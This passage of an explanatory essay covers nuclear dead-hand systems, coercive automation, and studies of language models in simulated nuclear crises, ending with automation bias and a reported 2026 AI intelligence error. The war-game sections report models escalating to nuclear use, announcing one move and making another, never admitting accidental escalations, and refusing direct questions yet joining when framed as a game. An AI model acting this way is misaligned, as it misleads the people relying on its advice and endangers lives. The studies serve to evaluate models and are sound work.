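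Daryl Kimball, who leads the Arms Control Association, wants the major nuclear powers to go further. In the association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), he calls on them to commit formally to effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, ideally in a binding agreement. He also suggests technical talks on automatic "firebreaks", which would block AI actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. The commitment should be easier to negotiate, because the United States, Russia and China have already accepted the principle in some form. Firebreaks would require them to discuss how their command systems work, which they have consistently been reluctant to do.

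## The case for automating nuclear retaliation

A few strategists argue that a machine should be able to retaliate against a nuclear attack. Their first concern is how little time a country would have to respond. In the 1950s, Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States. Missiles cut this to half an hour or less. *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) quotes a RAND Corporation engineer who says that a hypersonic cruise missile, flying at around five times the speed of sound, may leave six minutes between launch and impact. Stealthy cruise missiles fly low and may evade radar altogether.

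A first strike might come so quickly that it killed the president before he could give an order. Submarines at sea would survive, but their crews might wait for instructions from a government that no longer existed. An enemy who expected this might think it could attack without retaliation. If a machine was certain to retaliate, killing the president would not prevent it.

A simple calculation shows how likely retaliation has to be. Suppose a government would gain G from a first strike if nobody hit back, and lose L if somebody did. If p is the chance of retaliation, the strike pays on average only if:

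(1 − p)G > pL, or p < G / (G + L)

Retaliation doesn't have to be certain to deter an attacker, at least one that weighs expected gains against expected losses. For example, if (using invented figures) an attacker would gain 100 by destroying its enemy without retaliation, but would end up 1,000 worse off if it lost its own cities in return, any chance of retaliation above about 9 per cent would deter it. Automation would therefore matter most to a country whose chance of retaliating might otherwise fall very low, because it has few weapons, little warning or a vulnerable leadership.

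### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet Union had less warning than the United States, since it had no radars far beyond its own territory. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes the launch procedure it developed to cope with this:

1. In peacetime, the missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order.
2. If the warning system reported an attack, the duty officer at the General Staff set up a conference call with the country's leaders. The call probably had to include the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
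3. If they agreed, they used terminals in briefcases to send a "preliminary command". This made a launch possible without ordering one. It also authorised a reserve command post to give the order itself under certain conditions.
4. The reserve post had to confirm that nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory, and that it had lost both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post.
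5. It could then fire command missiles, which would broadcast the launch order directly to the silos and bypass every headquarters in between.

Perimeter was the system of command missiles used in the last step, though people often use the name for the whole arrangement. The leaders had to switch it on, and Podvig thinks someone at the reserve post would still have had to assess the situation before giving the order. Outsiders don't know how much freedom that person had. The designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

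### Where the legend begins

It is fairly well established that the system had command missiles and had to be activated in advance. Insiders disagree about whether it could have launched without a final human decision.

Hines, Mishulovich and Shull's *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (1995), a study for the Pentagon, includes a December 1992 interview with General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the missile forces' control systems. He said that a combination of light, radioactivity and air pressure would trigger the Soviet "Dead Hand" without anyone pushing a button. Asked whether an earthquake might set it off, he replied that the system was switched off and was only for a crisis. But another general, Andrian Danilevich, said that the Soviets had considered an automatic trigger too dangerous and unreliable, and had stopped developing it. *Previously Classified Interviews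 with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) notes that several other interviewees sided with Korobushin.

A Soviet document from 1985 supports Danilevich. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party's military industry department, complained that a proposal for fully automated retaliation had not received enough attention. Leaders would have activated the proposed system in a crisis, "with a notification to the adversary". He would hardly have complained if the system had already existed. Podvig's website, Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2006), concludes that the Soviet Union never built it. The document can't rule out a system that came later, but Podvig says the command system never operated in a fully automated mode.

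Other parts of the legend are easier to dismiss. The bomb that would poison the whole planet comes from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, whereas Perimeter would have launched ordinary missiles. *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, a later War on the Rocks article by Lowther and McGiffin, describes Perimeter as launching once it loses contact with the leadership. According to Podvig, there also had to be nuclear explosions.

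Sources disagree more seriously about how long the Soviet leaders themselves would have waited before launching. Podvig thinks they would have waited for the first explosions, partly because of what he learned from Gennady Khromov, who worked for decades with the Soviet military-industrial commission (Russian Nuclear Forces Project, 2019). Korobushin said his main objective had been a system that could launch as soon as it detected enemy launches. Both could be right, if engineers built a capability that the leaders didn't plan to use. Russia's present practice may also differ. Under its 2020 doctrine, Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons when it receives reliable data about a missile attack, though Podvig suspects that this provision may be there to keep enemies uncertain.

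The best argument for Perimeter is that it gave Soviet leaders a reason to wait. A leader who fears losing the ability to retaliate may launch on a doubtful warning. If he knows that others can retaliate after his death, he can wait to find out whether the warning is real. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes two of *Wired*'s sources, Valery Yarynich and a man named Zheleznyakov, who said this was the system's purpose. Zheleznyakov said it was meant "to cool down all these hotheads". This would help explain why the Soviets kept it secret, since a system meant to restrain a country's own generals works even if the enemy doesn't know about it. The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) adds that the Soviets also feared the United States might disable it.

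### An American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, considered three other ways to deal with shrinking decision time. The United States could make its forces better able to survive a first strike, for example by putting land-based missiles on roads and railways. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could station missiles close to its rivals, so they faced the same short warning and had a reason to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin saw drawbacks in all three. The first would mean accepting many American deaths and rewriting a modernisation plan that already cost $494 billion over ten years. They called the second antithetical to American values.

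Lowther and McGiffin's fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had approved in advance, and direct the forces to carry one out. They said it would go well beyond Perimeter, because it would choose the response from its own assessment of the incoming threat. That makes it more dangerous, because it might act on sensor data before anything had exploded. A false alarm like sunlight on clouds could never have satisfied Perimeter's conditions. They admitted that AI often fails and can't learn nuclear war by repetition, and said their main concern was the shrinking time to respond, whichever solution the country chose.

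Five years later they added that a new president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would remind the president of the chosen response during a real attack. In automatic mode, which the president could switch on in a crisis after telling the adversary, the system would match the attack to the closest scenario and authorise the response chosen for it. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree on what the sensors showed, and people would step in if the algorithms disagreed.

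The planning sessions are the strongest part of the proposal. Presidents don't take part in the regular nuclear exercises, so a president might face the decision for the first time during an attack, with minutes to make it. Choices made calmly in advance could well be better. But the planning sessions and the reminder would work without an automatic mode. Lowther and McGiffin also say their design avoids giving AI authority over the decision, but this is true only of the choice of response. The software would still determine whether an attack was under way, the judgement that officers got right in the false alarms of the Cold War.

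### Other ways to guarantee retaliation

The most common reply is that a country with missile submarines at sea doesn't need to retaliate within minutes. Soviet planners accepted a much weaker guarantee of retaliation. In one document that Podvig cites, they assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

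Retaliating quickly might not achieve much anyway. William Odom, the White House aide who later passed the false warnings to Brzezinski, objected in 1979 to a plan to launch land-based missiles on electronic warning. According to the National Security Archive (2019), he wrote that the warning systems were "just not good enough" and that the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos.

Submarines don't solve the problem of who gives the order if the leadership is dead, but this can be addressed without having software decide anything. The Soviet Union delegated the power in advance to people in a protected place, under strict conditions. An officer might launch without good reason, but the conditions reduce that danger, and the officer can still doubt what the instruments show. Command missiles and airborne command posts can then transmit the order if ordinary communications fail.

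Better warning would also help, by giving the president more time to consider waiting out an attack. Chris McGuire favours using AI for warning but wants a person to make the first decision to use nuclear weapons. He told ChinaTalk that AI might make some of the later decisions in a nuclear war. That comes close to accepting automation in the situation Perimeter was meant for, when the bombs have fallen and the leaders are dead.

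A dead hand also has to prevent more wars than it starts. Suppose a country faces a one in 1,000 chance each year of an attack on its leadership, and automation would halve that chance. If a war started by mistake would be as bad as one started by such an attack, the system would be worth having only if it launched by mistake less than once in 2,000 years. No operating record could be long enough to confirm a rate that low. Switching the system on only in a crisis would reduce the time at risk, but false alarms may be most likely then.

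### Automated missile defence

Speed is a good reason to automate missile defence but a poor reason to automate retaliation. An interceptor has to hit the incoming missile before it lands, whereas a submarine can retaliate days later.

Mistakes by an automated defence would also do less damage than mistaken retaliation. A defence that fires at a reflection wastes an interceptor and could hit an airliner, so it needs limits on when and where it may fire, but it would not destroy a city. However, if the interceptors carry nuclear warheads, as some did during the Cold War, automating defence also means automating the use of nuclear weapons. Defence also cannot replace deterrence at present. Lowther and McGiffin quote another RAND researcher as saying that the United States had no effective defence against hypersonic weapons. A very effective defence might also alarm other countries, which could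 fear that its owner would strike first and shoot down the missiles fired in retaliation.

### Automation as a threat

So far this section has discussed automated systems that only respond to a nuclear attack. Schwartz and Horowitz warn in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that a state could also use such a system for coercion, by invading a neighbour and threatening automatic nuclear strikes on anyone who helps the neighbour.

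Such threats are normally hard to believe, because carrying them out would invite destruction in return. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Giving a computer launch authority would work in the same way, because the computer would not avoid a suicidal launch unless someone had programmed it to.

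By the earlier formula, if a government values defending a small ally at 20 and avoiding a nuclear strike at 1,000, it will intervene unless it thinks the chance of a strike is above about 2 per cent. It would send its forces if it saw a 1 per cent chance that an enemy leader would knowingly start a nuclear war, but not if it thought a machine was 50 per cent likely to fire. Automation can therefore add much more credibility to a threat that nobody believed than to the threat to answer a nuclear attack, which most governments already believe.

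### The Estonia experiment

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested this in three surveys of British citizens and members of parliament, described in *Delegating Destruction*. The scenario is set in 2030, when Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision, while in the other AI will launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

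Each citizen read one version, while the MPs read both in random order. The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the ordinary one.

| | 800 citizens, September 2023 | About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of a Russian nuclear strike if NATO acts | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (about 39% for both) |
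| Support for British military action | Lower | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of an accidental strike | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first survey, 20 per cent of citizens strongly opposed military action when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 per cent when it wasn't. That survey stated explicitly that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The second survey omitted this statement, which made it a harder test and may explain the weaker result.

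Puzzlingly, the MPs were less willing to act even though they didn't think a strike was any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates for a machine, which can't be bargained with, or that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse for backing down. The MPs could also have guessed what the researchers were looking for by comparing the two versions.

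The effects are real but limited. Between 42 and 47 per cent of citizens in the first survey still supported military action. Automation also didn't significantly increase their support for higher military spending or their opposition to nuclear disarmament, perhaps because any nuclear threat had already hardened their views. A survey can't reproduce the fear and secret advice of a real crisis, and few MPs are nuclear experts. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that the MPs' unchanged estimates suggest only a limited incentive to automate. They oppose building such systems, but want governments to prepare for rivals who might build them.

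### Why a state might bluff

Any real government would have to prove that the machine is on, a problem the surveys removed. Rivals can't easily see whether software has a hidden override, so a leader could announce an automatic system, secretly keep the decision for himself, and still frighten rivals somewhat without the risk of the machine launching by mistake. Schwartz and Horowitz think such a claim could help even if people only half believed it. They suggest that a state might make the claim more convincing with a test, public statements or private messages, or might deliberately stay vague about whether the system is automatic.

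But the same hidden override makes an honest announcement of automatic retaliation hard to believe. If rivals suspect that the leader can still stop the launch, they will treat his threat like any other threat. If they ignore it and nothing happens, his next threat will be weaker. If a bluff succeeds, a frightened rival might respond by building a real automatic system.

A state could also deny having a system that it has built. It might do so to stop an enemy from finding and disabling the system, or to avoid condemnation, especially if it had promised to keep humans in control. But the system would then fail to deter others.

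### AI as an adviser

One can support using AI in nuclear planning without supporting a dead hand. Robert Peters, a national security specialist at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues that responsible nuclear powers can't leave the decision to a computer. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), he quotes retired general John Shanahan, who thinks the risks of greatly speeding up nuclear decisions or reducing human involvement in them probably outweigh the benefits.

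Peters does want AI to help commanders predict how an enemy would respond. If the United States destroyed a Chinese naval base with conventional weapons, for example, a model might estimate a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 per cent chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat these estimates as one input among several. Peters says that if AI can predict such reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it. That condition is reasonable but hard to check. There have been too few nuclear crises to show whether the 10 per cent estimate should have been 1 per cent, and that difference could determine whether a president attacks.

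## How AI models behave in simulated nuclear crises

Peters wants AI to predict how an enemy would react in a nuclear crisis. Most experiments have instead examined how AI models act when they play the leader themselves. No military is publicly planning to give them that role. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). Payne ran the best-known of these experiments and thinks they matter because models already advise human strategists and will probably do so more. Peters recounts that General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2025 that the command would use AI to speed up decisions but keep it subordinate to human authority.

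Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models run invented countries for *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, an earlier study that shaped this research. Most of the models escalated, and some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The players had 21 possible actions over two moves, and the models and experts agreed on about half of the actions. The other results depended on the model and on how the researchers used it. For example, the models' aggressiveness changed with whether they wrote out a discussion among the players or only stated what the team would do. The models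 also failed to reflect differences in the players' backgrounds and preferences.

### Payne's war game

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once. The models led two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more warheads, while the other had a much larger army.

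On each turn, both players chose at the same time from 30 options:

- eight concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender
- a return to the positions before the crisis
- eleven kinds of non-nuclear pressure, from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war
- ten nuclear options, from announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration" to destroying the enemy's capital and other cities

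Payne gave each option a score, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but showed the models only the descriptions. Before acting, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move and announced its own intended move, but it could then make a different one.

The player who chose the higher option gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two scores, and a player with a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear moves also had a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that raised the move by one to three options. Only the player who had the accident knew that it wasn't deliberate.

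### What the 95 per cent measures

In Payne's paper, both sides made at least a nuclear signal in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent), and at least one side did so in every game. What Payne calls tactical nuclear use, meaning the use of nuclear weapons against military targets without destroying cities, also occurred in 20 games (95 per cent).

King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), has the first figure in its headline but quotes Payne on the second. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reports that a tactical weapon exploded in 20 of the 21 games. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* says nuclear escalation was "unavoidable" in nearly every scenario, but notes that the paper had not been peer-reviewed.

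The widely quoted figure comes from Payne's count of games in which at least one side reached a score of 450, which is a limited nuclear strike, or higher. This happened in 20 of the 21 games, but some of them may not have included a nuclear strike, because two of the higher options, at 850 and 950, are threats against cities. According to Payne, players made threats like these three times before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If that happened in three separate games and nobody fired later, only 17 games, or 81 per cent, included a nuclear strike. Some players could also have passed 450 by accident rather than by choice. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond the lowest nuclear option in 40 turns.

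The figure also counts games, not decisions. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, or 31 moves for the two players together, and one nuclear strike at any point was enough. If each move had only a 2 per cent chance of being a strike, the share of games with at least one would be:

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47 per cent

On the same assumptions, a chance of about 9 per cent per move would be enough to reach 95 per cent. That is still an alarming rate for a decision to use nuclear weapons, but it is much lower than choosing them on 95 per cent of moves.

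All-out nuclear war occurred in three games. Gemini chose it in one. GPT-5.2 reached it in the other two only because accidents raised its chosen moves, 950 in one game and 725 in the other, to all-out war. In some footnotes, Payne writes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, which contradicts his main text. The LessWrong post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises the accident rule and notes that both games ended immediately, so neither player could respond.

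### The effect of deadlines

Nine of the games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side holding more territory at the deadline won. The table shows each model's results. The percentages include both sides of the game each model played against itself, but the win counts exclude that game.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
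|---|---|---|---|
| Reached 450 or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached 850 or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14%, both by accident |
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but went further than announced in most of its more serious moves. Gemini was hard to predict at every level. GPT-5.2 changed the most, depending on whether the game had a deadline. Without one, it was so restrained that opponents learned they could ignore its threats. It reached 450 in only one game in six without a deadline, but in every game with one. In one game, when it was behind on the last turn, it reasoned that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat".

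The deadline may not be the only reason for this change, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. In one, each player was told that the enemy was about to launch a massive nuclear strike and that failing to act first meant "certain destruction". In another, all options had to be considered to save the regime. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two effects. But GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons in both of its deadline games over mineral deposits, where its country's survival wasn't at stake, which suggests that the deadline mattered too. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would settle the question. The answer matters for launch decisions because a president who must respond before enemy missiles land also faces a deadline.

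### Did the game make them escalate?

No model chose any of the eight concessions in any of the 21 games. The mildest move any model made was to return to the positions before the crisis, which accounted for about 7 per cent of moves. Nuclear strikes rarely made an opponent back down; Payne's paper gives the rate as 18 per cent in one place and 14 per cent in another. Accidents occurred in 18 games, but no model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, even though the instructions prompted it to consider doing so. Models also tended to mistake their opponents' accidents for deliberate aggression.

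The rules explain some of this behaviour. A player gained territory by choosing a higher option than its opponent, so a concession usually meant losing ground. A player could also win after a nuclear exchange, whereas a real leader would care about the people who would die and what would be left of their country. But the rules can't explain everything, because GPT-5.2 never went beyond a nuclear signal when it played itself under the same rules.

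A small test in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) suggests that escalation comes from the players' goals. League and Dawson, analysts at the US nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, had AI players lead two nuclear powers with a long-running border dispute and set their own aims. The countries carried out some demonstrations of their nuclear weapons but avoided war. When one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons, the players still avoided war, this time without the demonstrations. But once League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players began using nuclear weapons.

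League and Dawson suspect that escalation comes from the objectives players are given, while the analysts Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blame training text that contains far more about coercion and deterrence than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell which explanation is right. Their players also described moves in their own words instead of choosing from a list, which might have made them less aggressive. They propose running one model through one scenario a few hundred times, varying the goals separately from the way players choose moves.

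### Fiction, wording and missing humans

A model's move in a game may be a poor guide to the advice it would give in a real crisis. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike. When the same decision was a move in an academic game, all nine models in the study took part. This shows that the setting changes what the models are willing to do, but it doesn't prove that they thought the game was fiction and the direct question was real.

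In Touchent's game, two countries compete for an imaginary resource called "oranium", and only one of them has nuclear weapons. Launching them wins the game immediately, and the other country cannot retaliate. Every model received the same history of nine earlier rounds, and Touchent changed only the language. Some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. A good adviser's view of whether to start a nuclear war should not depend on the language they reason in.

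The roles might also have influenced the models in Payne's simulations. He described one leader to them as cautious and intellectual, and the other as unpredictable, cunning and dramatic. Gemini described using its "unpredictable reputation" as a tool, and so did Claude when it played the second leader. Payne replies that each model played both roles and kept its distinctive style in each. This is good evidence that the models differ, but the descriptions could still have made all of them more theatrical.

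Models may also repeat history instead of thinking about the current situation. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic war games in which France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model in a nuclear crisis might similarly repeat arguments from Cold War strategy books.

No people played Payne's game, so it can't show whether models are more willing than humans to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter Import AI (2026) nevertheless said that models use them earlier and more often than humans "in the same scenarios". Payne contrasts the models with real leaders, who have not used nuclear weapons since 1945, but leaders know they face real consequences that people playing a game do not. A fair comparison would be with people who played by the same rules, though even they wouldn't feel the fear that Payne thinks restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev during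 the Cuban missile crisis.

The results may also not apply to the models companies sell now, because none of the models named in these studies was released after mid-2026. Newer models could be more cautious, or they could be better at recognising a test.

### Whether different models escalate alike

A government might hope to balance an aggressive AI adviser with a cautious one. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI ran the largest comparison of models so far, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). They gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening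 or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons.

The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of GLM's nuclear answers were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation at all, in 58 per cent. The rates of nuclear threats and use are much lower than Payne's, but they come from single recommendations, not long games against an opponent.

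Of the 28 possible pairs of the eight models, 27 differed significantly in how they answered the escalation questions. This diversity may be less useful than it looks, because many models also gave inconsistent answers when asked the same question repeatedly. All five answers to the same escalation question matched only 43 per cent of the time. Two AI advisers could therefore disagree by chance, and asking again might reverse their positions.

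Models that escalate at different rates could also still make their mistakes in the same cases. ERNIE and GLM would both recommend nuclear options in about 2 per cent of cases if their recommendations were independent, but in 8 per cent if they overlapped as much as possible. Jensen and colleagues have published the models' answers, so other researchers could measure the overlap. One sign of overlap is that seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. This shared tendency may or may not be a mistake, because good advice could differ between countries.

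Payne's results contain a more worrying sign. The table shows the average score of each model's moves.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a deadline | 187 | 183 | 78 |
| With a deadline | 198 | 180 | 200 |

GPT-5.2 was far more cautious than the other two models when there was no deadline, but all three were about equally cautious on average when there was one. A government that had added GPT-5.2 to its advisers as a cautious voice could have lost that caution when time was short. This is only one set of games, and the earlier doubts about the scenarios still apply, but it suggests that anyone testing models for diversity should test them under time pressure.

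### What planners could still learn

Planners may find these games useful even if they never let a model make a decision. Human players are expensive to bring together, and their backgrounds and moods vary. AI players can complete hundreds of games in hours, and a researcher can change one detail at a time and record the reasoning the models generate. Payne suggests using these simulations to look for weaknesses in deterrence arrangements and alliances.

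League and Dawson point out that running the same model a thousand times measures its biases more precisely but doesn't remove them. To find out whether a model predicts people well, researchers have to compare it with something else, such as human players, historical crises or the mathematically best strategy in a simple game. No evidence from a nuclear war exists, and none of these comparisons can fully replace it. League and Dawson agree with Panda and Reddie that games between AI players reveal much more about the models than about how humans would fight.

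That is less of a drawback if a planner wants to understand the models themselves. If a rival government relies on AI advisers, it would help to know what they tend to recommend and which wordings or deadlines change their advice. Governments could also test their own advisers this way before a crisis. The games are more useful for finding questions to ask about human leaders than for estimating how likely those leaders are to act a certain way. For example, no model in Payne's games admitted to an accident, so officials could rehearse how they would tell an enemy that a strike had been a mistake and work out what would convince the enemy.

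## Whether a human in the loop is a real check

A president who approves a launch is a check on the software only if he can tell when it is wrong. Bruce Blair's timeline gives him about seven minutes to deliberate. If AI has filtered everything he sees in that time, he may approve whatever it recommends. The launch would still satisfy the promise Biden and Xi made in 2024, even though nobody had checked the facts. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, says that too much deference can turn a human in the loop into a human on the loop, who only observes what the machine decides.

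### One warning, from satellite to president

Suppose that sunlight on high clouds looks to a satellite like the exhaust of three missiles, and that AI handles every stage of the warning. (The example is invented, and nothing public suggests that the United States uses AI this widely.)

1. A model that classifies heat signals labels the glare as three launches. Its training data contained few clouds at that angle, but it gives a confidence of 97 per cent.
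2. A second program combines this result with radar data. It gives extra weight to echoes near a reported launch, so it matches the three "missiles" with faint echoes that it would normally discard as debris.
3. A language model writes a short summary for the warning officers and leaves out how faint the echoes were.
4. The officers have about three minutes to report their confidence. They see the summary and a map with three tracks, and they choose "high".
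5. Planning software puts one strike option at the top of a list. The president sees the list, the map and the word "high", and approves the first option.

The officers and the president all took part, but none of them saw the satellite image or the original radar echoes. The second step does the most damage because it defeats the rule that two independent kinds of sensor must agree. The satellite's mistake changed how the software read the radar, so the agreement between the two confirms very little.

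An officer could still catch the error by phoning the radar station, as officers phoned NORAD during the false alarm of June 1980. But this would work only if the officer had a reason to call and someone at the station was looking at data the software hadn't processed.

### How readily people defer to machines

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People may fail to act because the machine gave no alert, or they may follow a wrong recommendation. In nuclear warning, the first could mean missing a real attack, and the second retaliating for an attack that never happened.

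In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn studied how people respond to advice from AI, using 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants tried to identify an aircraft, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm's advice. Those who knew a little about AI relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Participants' responses also depended on the difficulty of the task, their general trust in AI and how competent the adviser sounded.

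The experiment applies more to warning officers than to presidents, because Horowitz and Kahn chose a task that fairly junior military staff would do. A survey also can't reproduce the fear of an incoming attack. Still, a president who has used a chatbot a few times might well belong to the group that trusts AI too much.

Soldiers may do better than the public. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education on the same task. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and judged better when to trust the algorithm. This may be because West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, though the researchers say they can't prove it. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey, and those who did may also have been more interested in AI than the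 rest.

Deferring to machines has already killed people in combat. In 2003, US Patriot air and missile defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft in two accidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the automated systems that track objects and identify them as friendly or hostile. People also made mistakes, and established practice favoured the automated settings. An organisation can therefore build automation bias into its routine, so that an operator who questions the screen departs from normal procedure.

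Ignoring a machine can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead. Telling officers to distrust AI would therefore not be enough, because they need evidence from outside the system to know when it is wrong.

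### When better software makes people less careful

Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), who reported that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. This is understandable, because someone who has checked a machine many times and found nothing wrong has little reason to check again.

The number of false alarms that people accept as real is:

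false alarms × (1 − share that people catch)

The table uses invented figures for a warning system that now gives 100 false alarms over some long period. AI reduces this to 10.

| | False alarms | Share that people catch | False alarms accepted as real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present software, alert officers | 100 | 99% | 1 |
| AI, equally alert officers | 10 | 99% | 0.1 |
| AI, less alert officers | 10 | 90% | 1 |
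| AI, officers who mostly trust it | 10 | 50% | 5 |

If officers stayed alert, the AI would make a mistaken launch much less likely. If they caught only 90 per cent of false alarms, that benefit would disappear, and if they caught only 50 per cent, a mistaken launch would be five times as likely as before.

Most jobs don't carry this risk, because the people in them already miss many errors. If officers caught only half of today's 100 false alarms, they would accept 50, and AI that cut the total to ten would help even if the officers stopped checking. But in nuclear warning, people have so far caught every false alarm before it led to a launch. Although that record is short, it means that if officers became less vigilant, the harm could outweigh a large improvement in the software.

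### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an AI error apparently almost caused a confrontation with China. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An intelligence report circulating in the US military had claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, a summary of CNN's account, describes armed personnel preparing to board the ship and military aircraft already in the air. Officials looked more closely at the intelligence only at that point. They found that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and the military called off the operation.

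The error spread much like the one in the invented warning. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, a format commanders are used to trusting. By then, commanders could not easily tell a chatbot's mistake from the work of experienced analysts.

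The public evidence for this comes from CNN's four anonymous sources. One of them called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", but CNN couldn't determine what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the Middle East, had no immediate comment. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* cautions that the material the senators released doesn't independently establish what happened. The case is credible enough to take seriously, but the details could change.

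The senators also mentioned a US strike in Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting platform had reportedly relied on outdated geographical data. It is less clear who was to blame for that. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported in March that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans for an attack on an elementary school that killed more than 150 people. Outdated map data can mislead a person as easily as a program, so adding a human to the loop won't help unless that person checks how old the data is.

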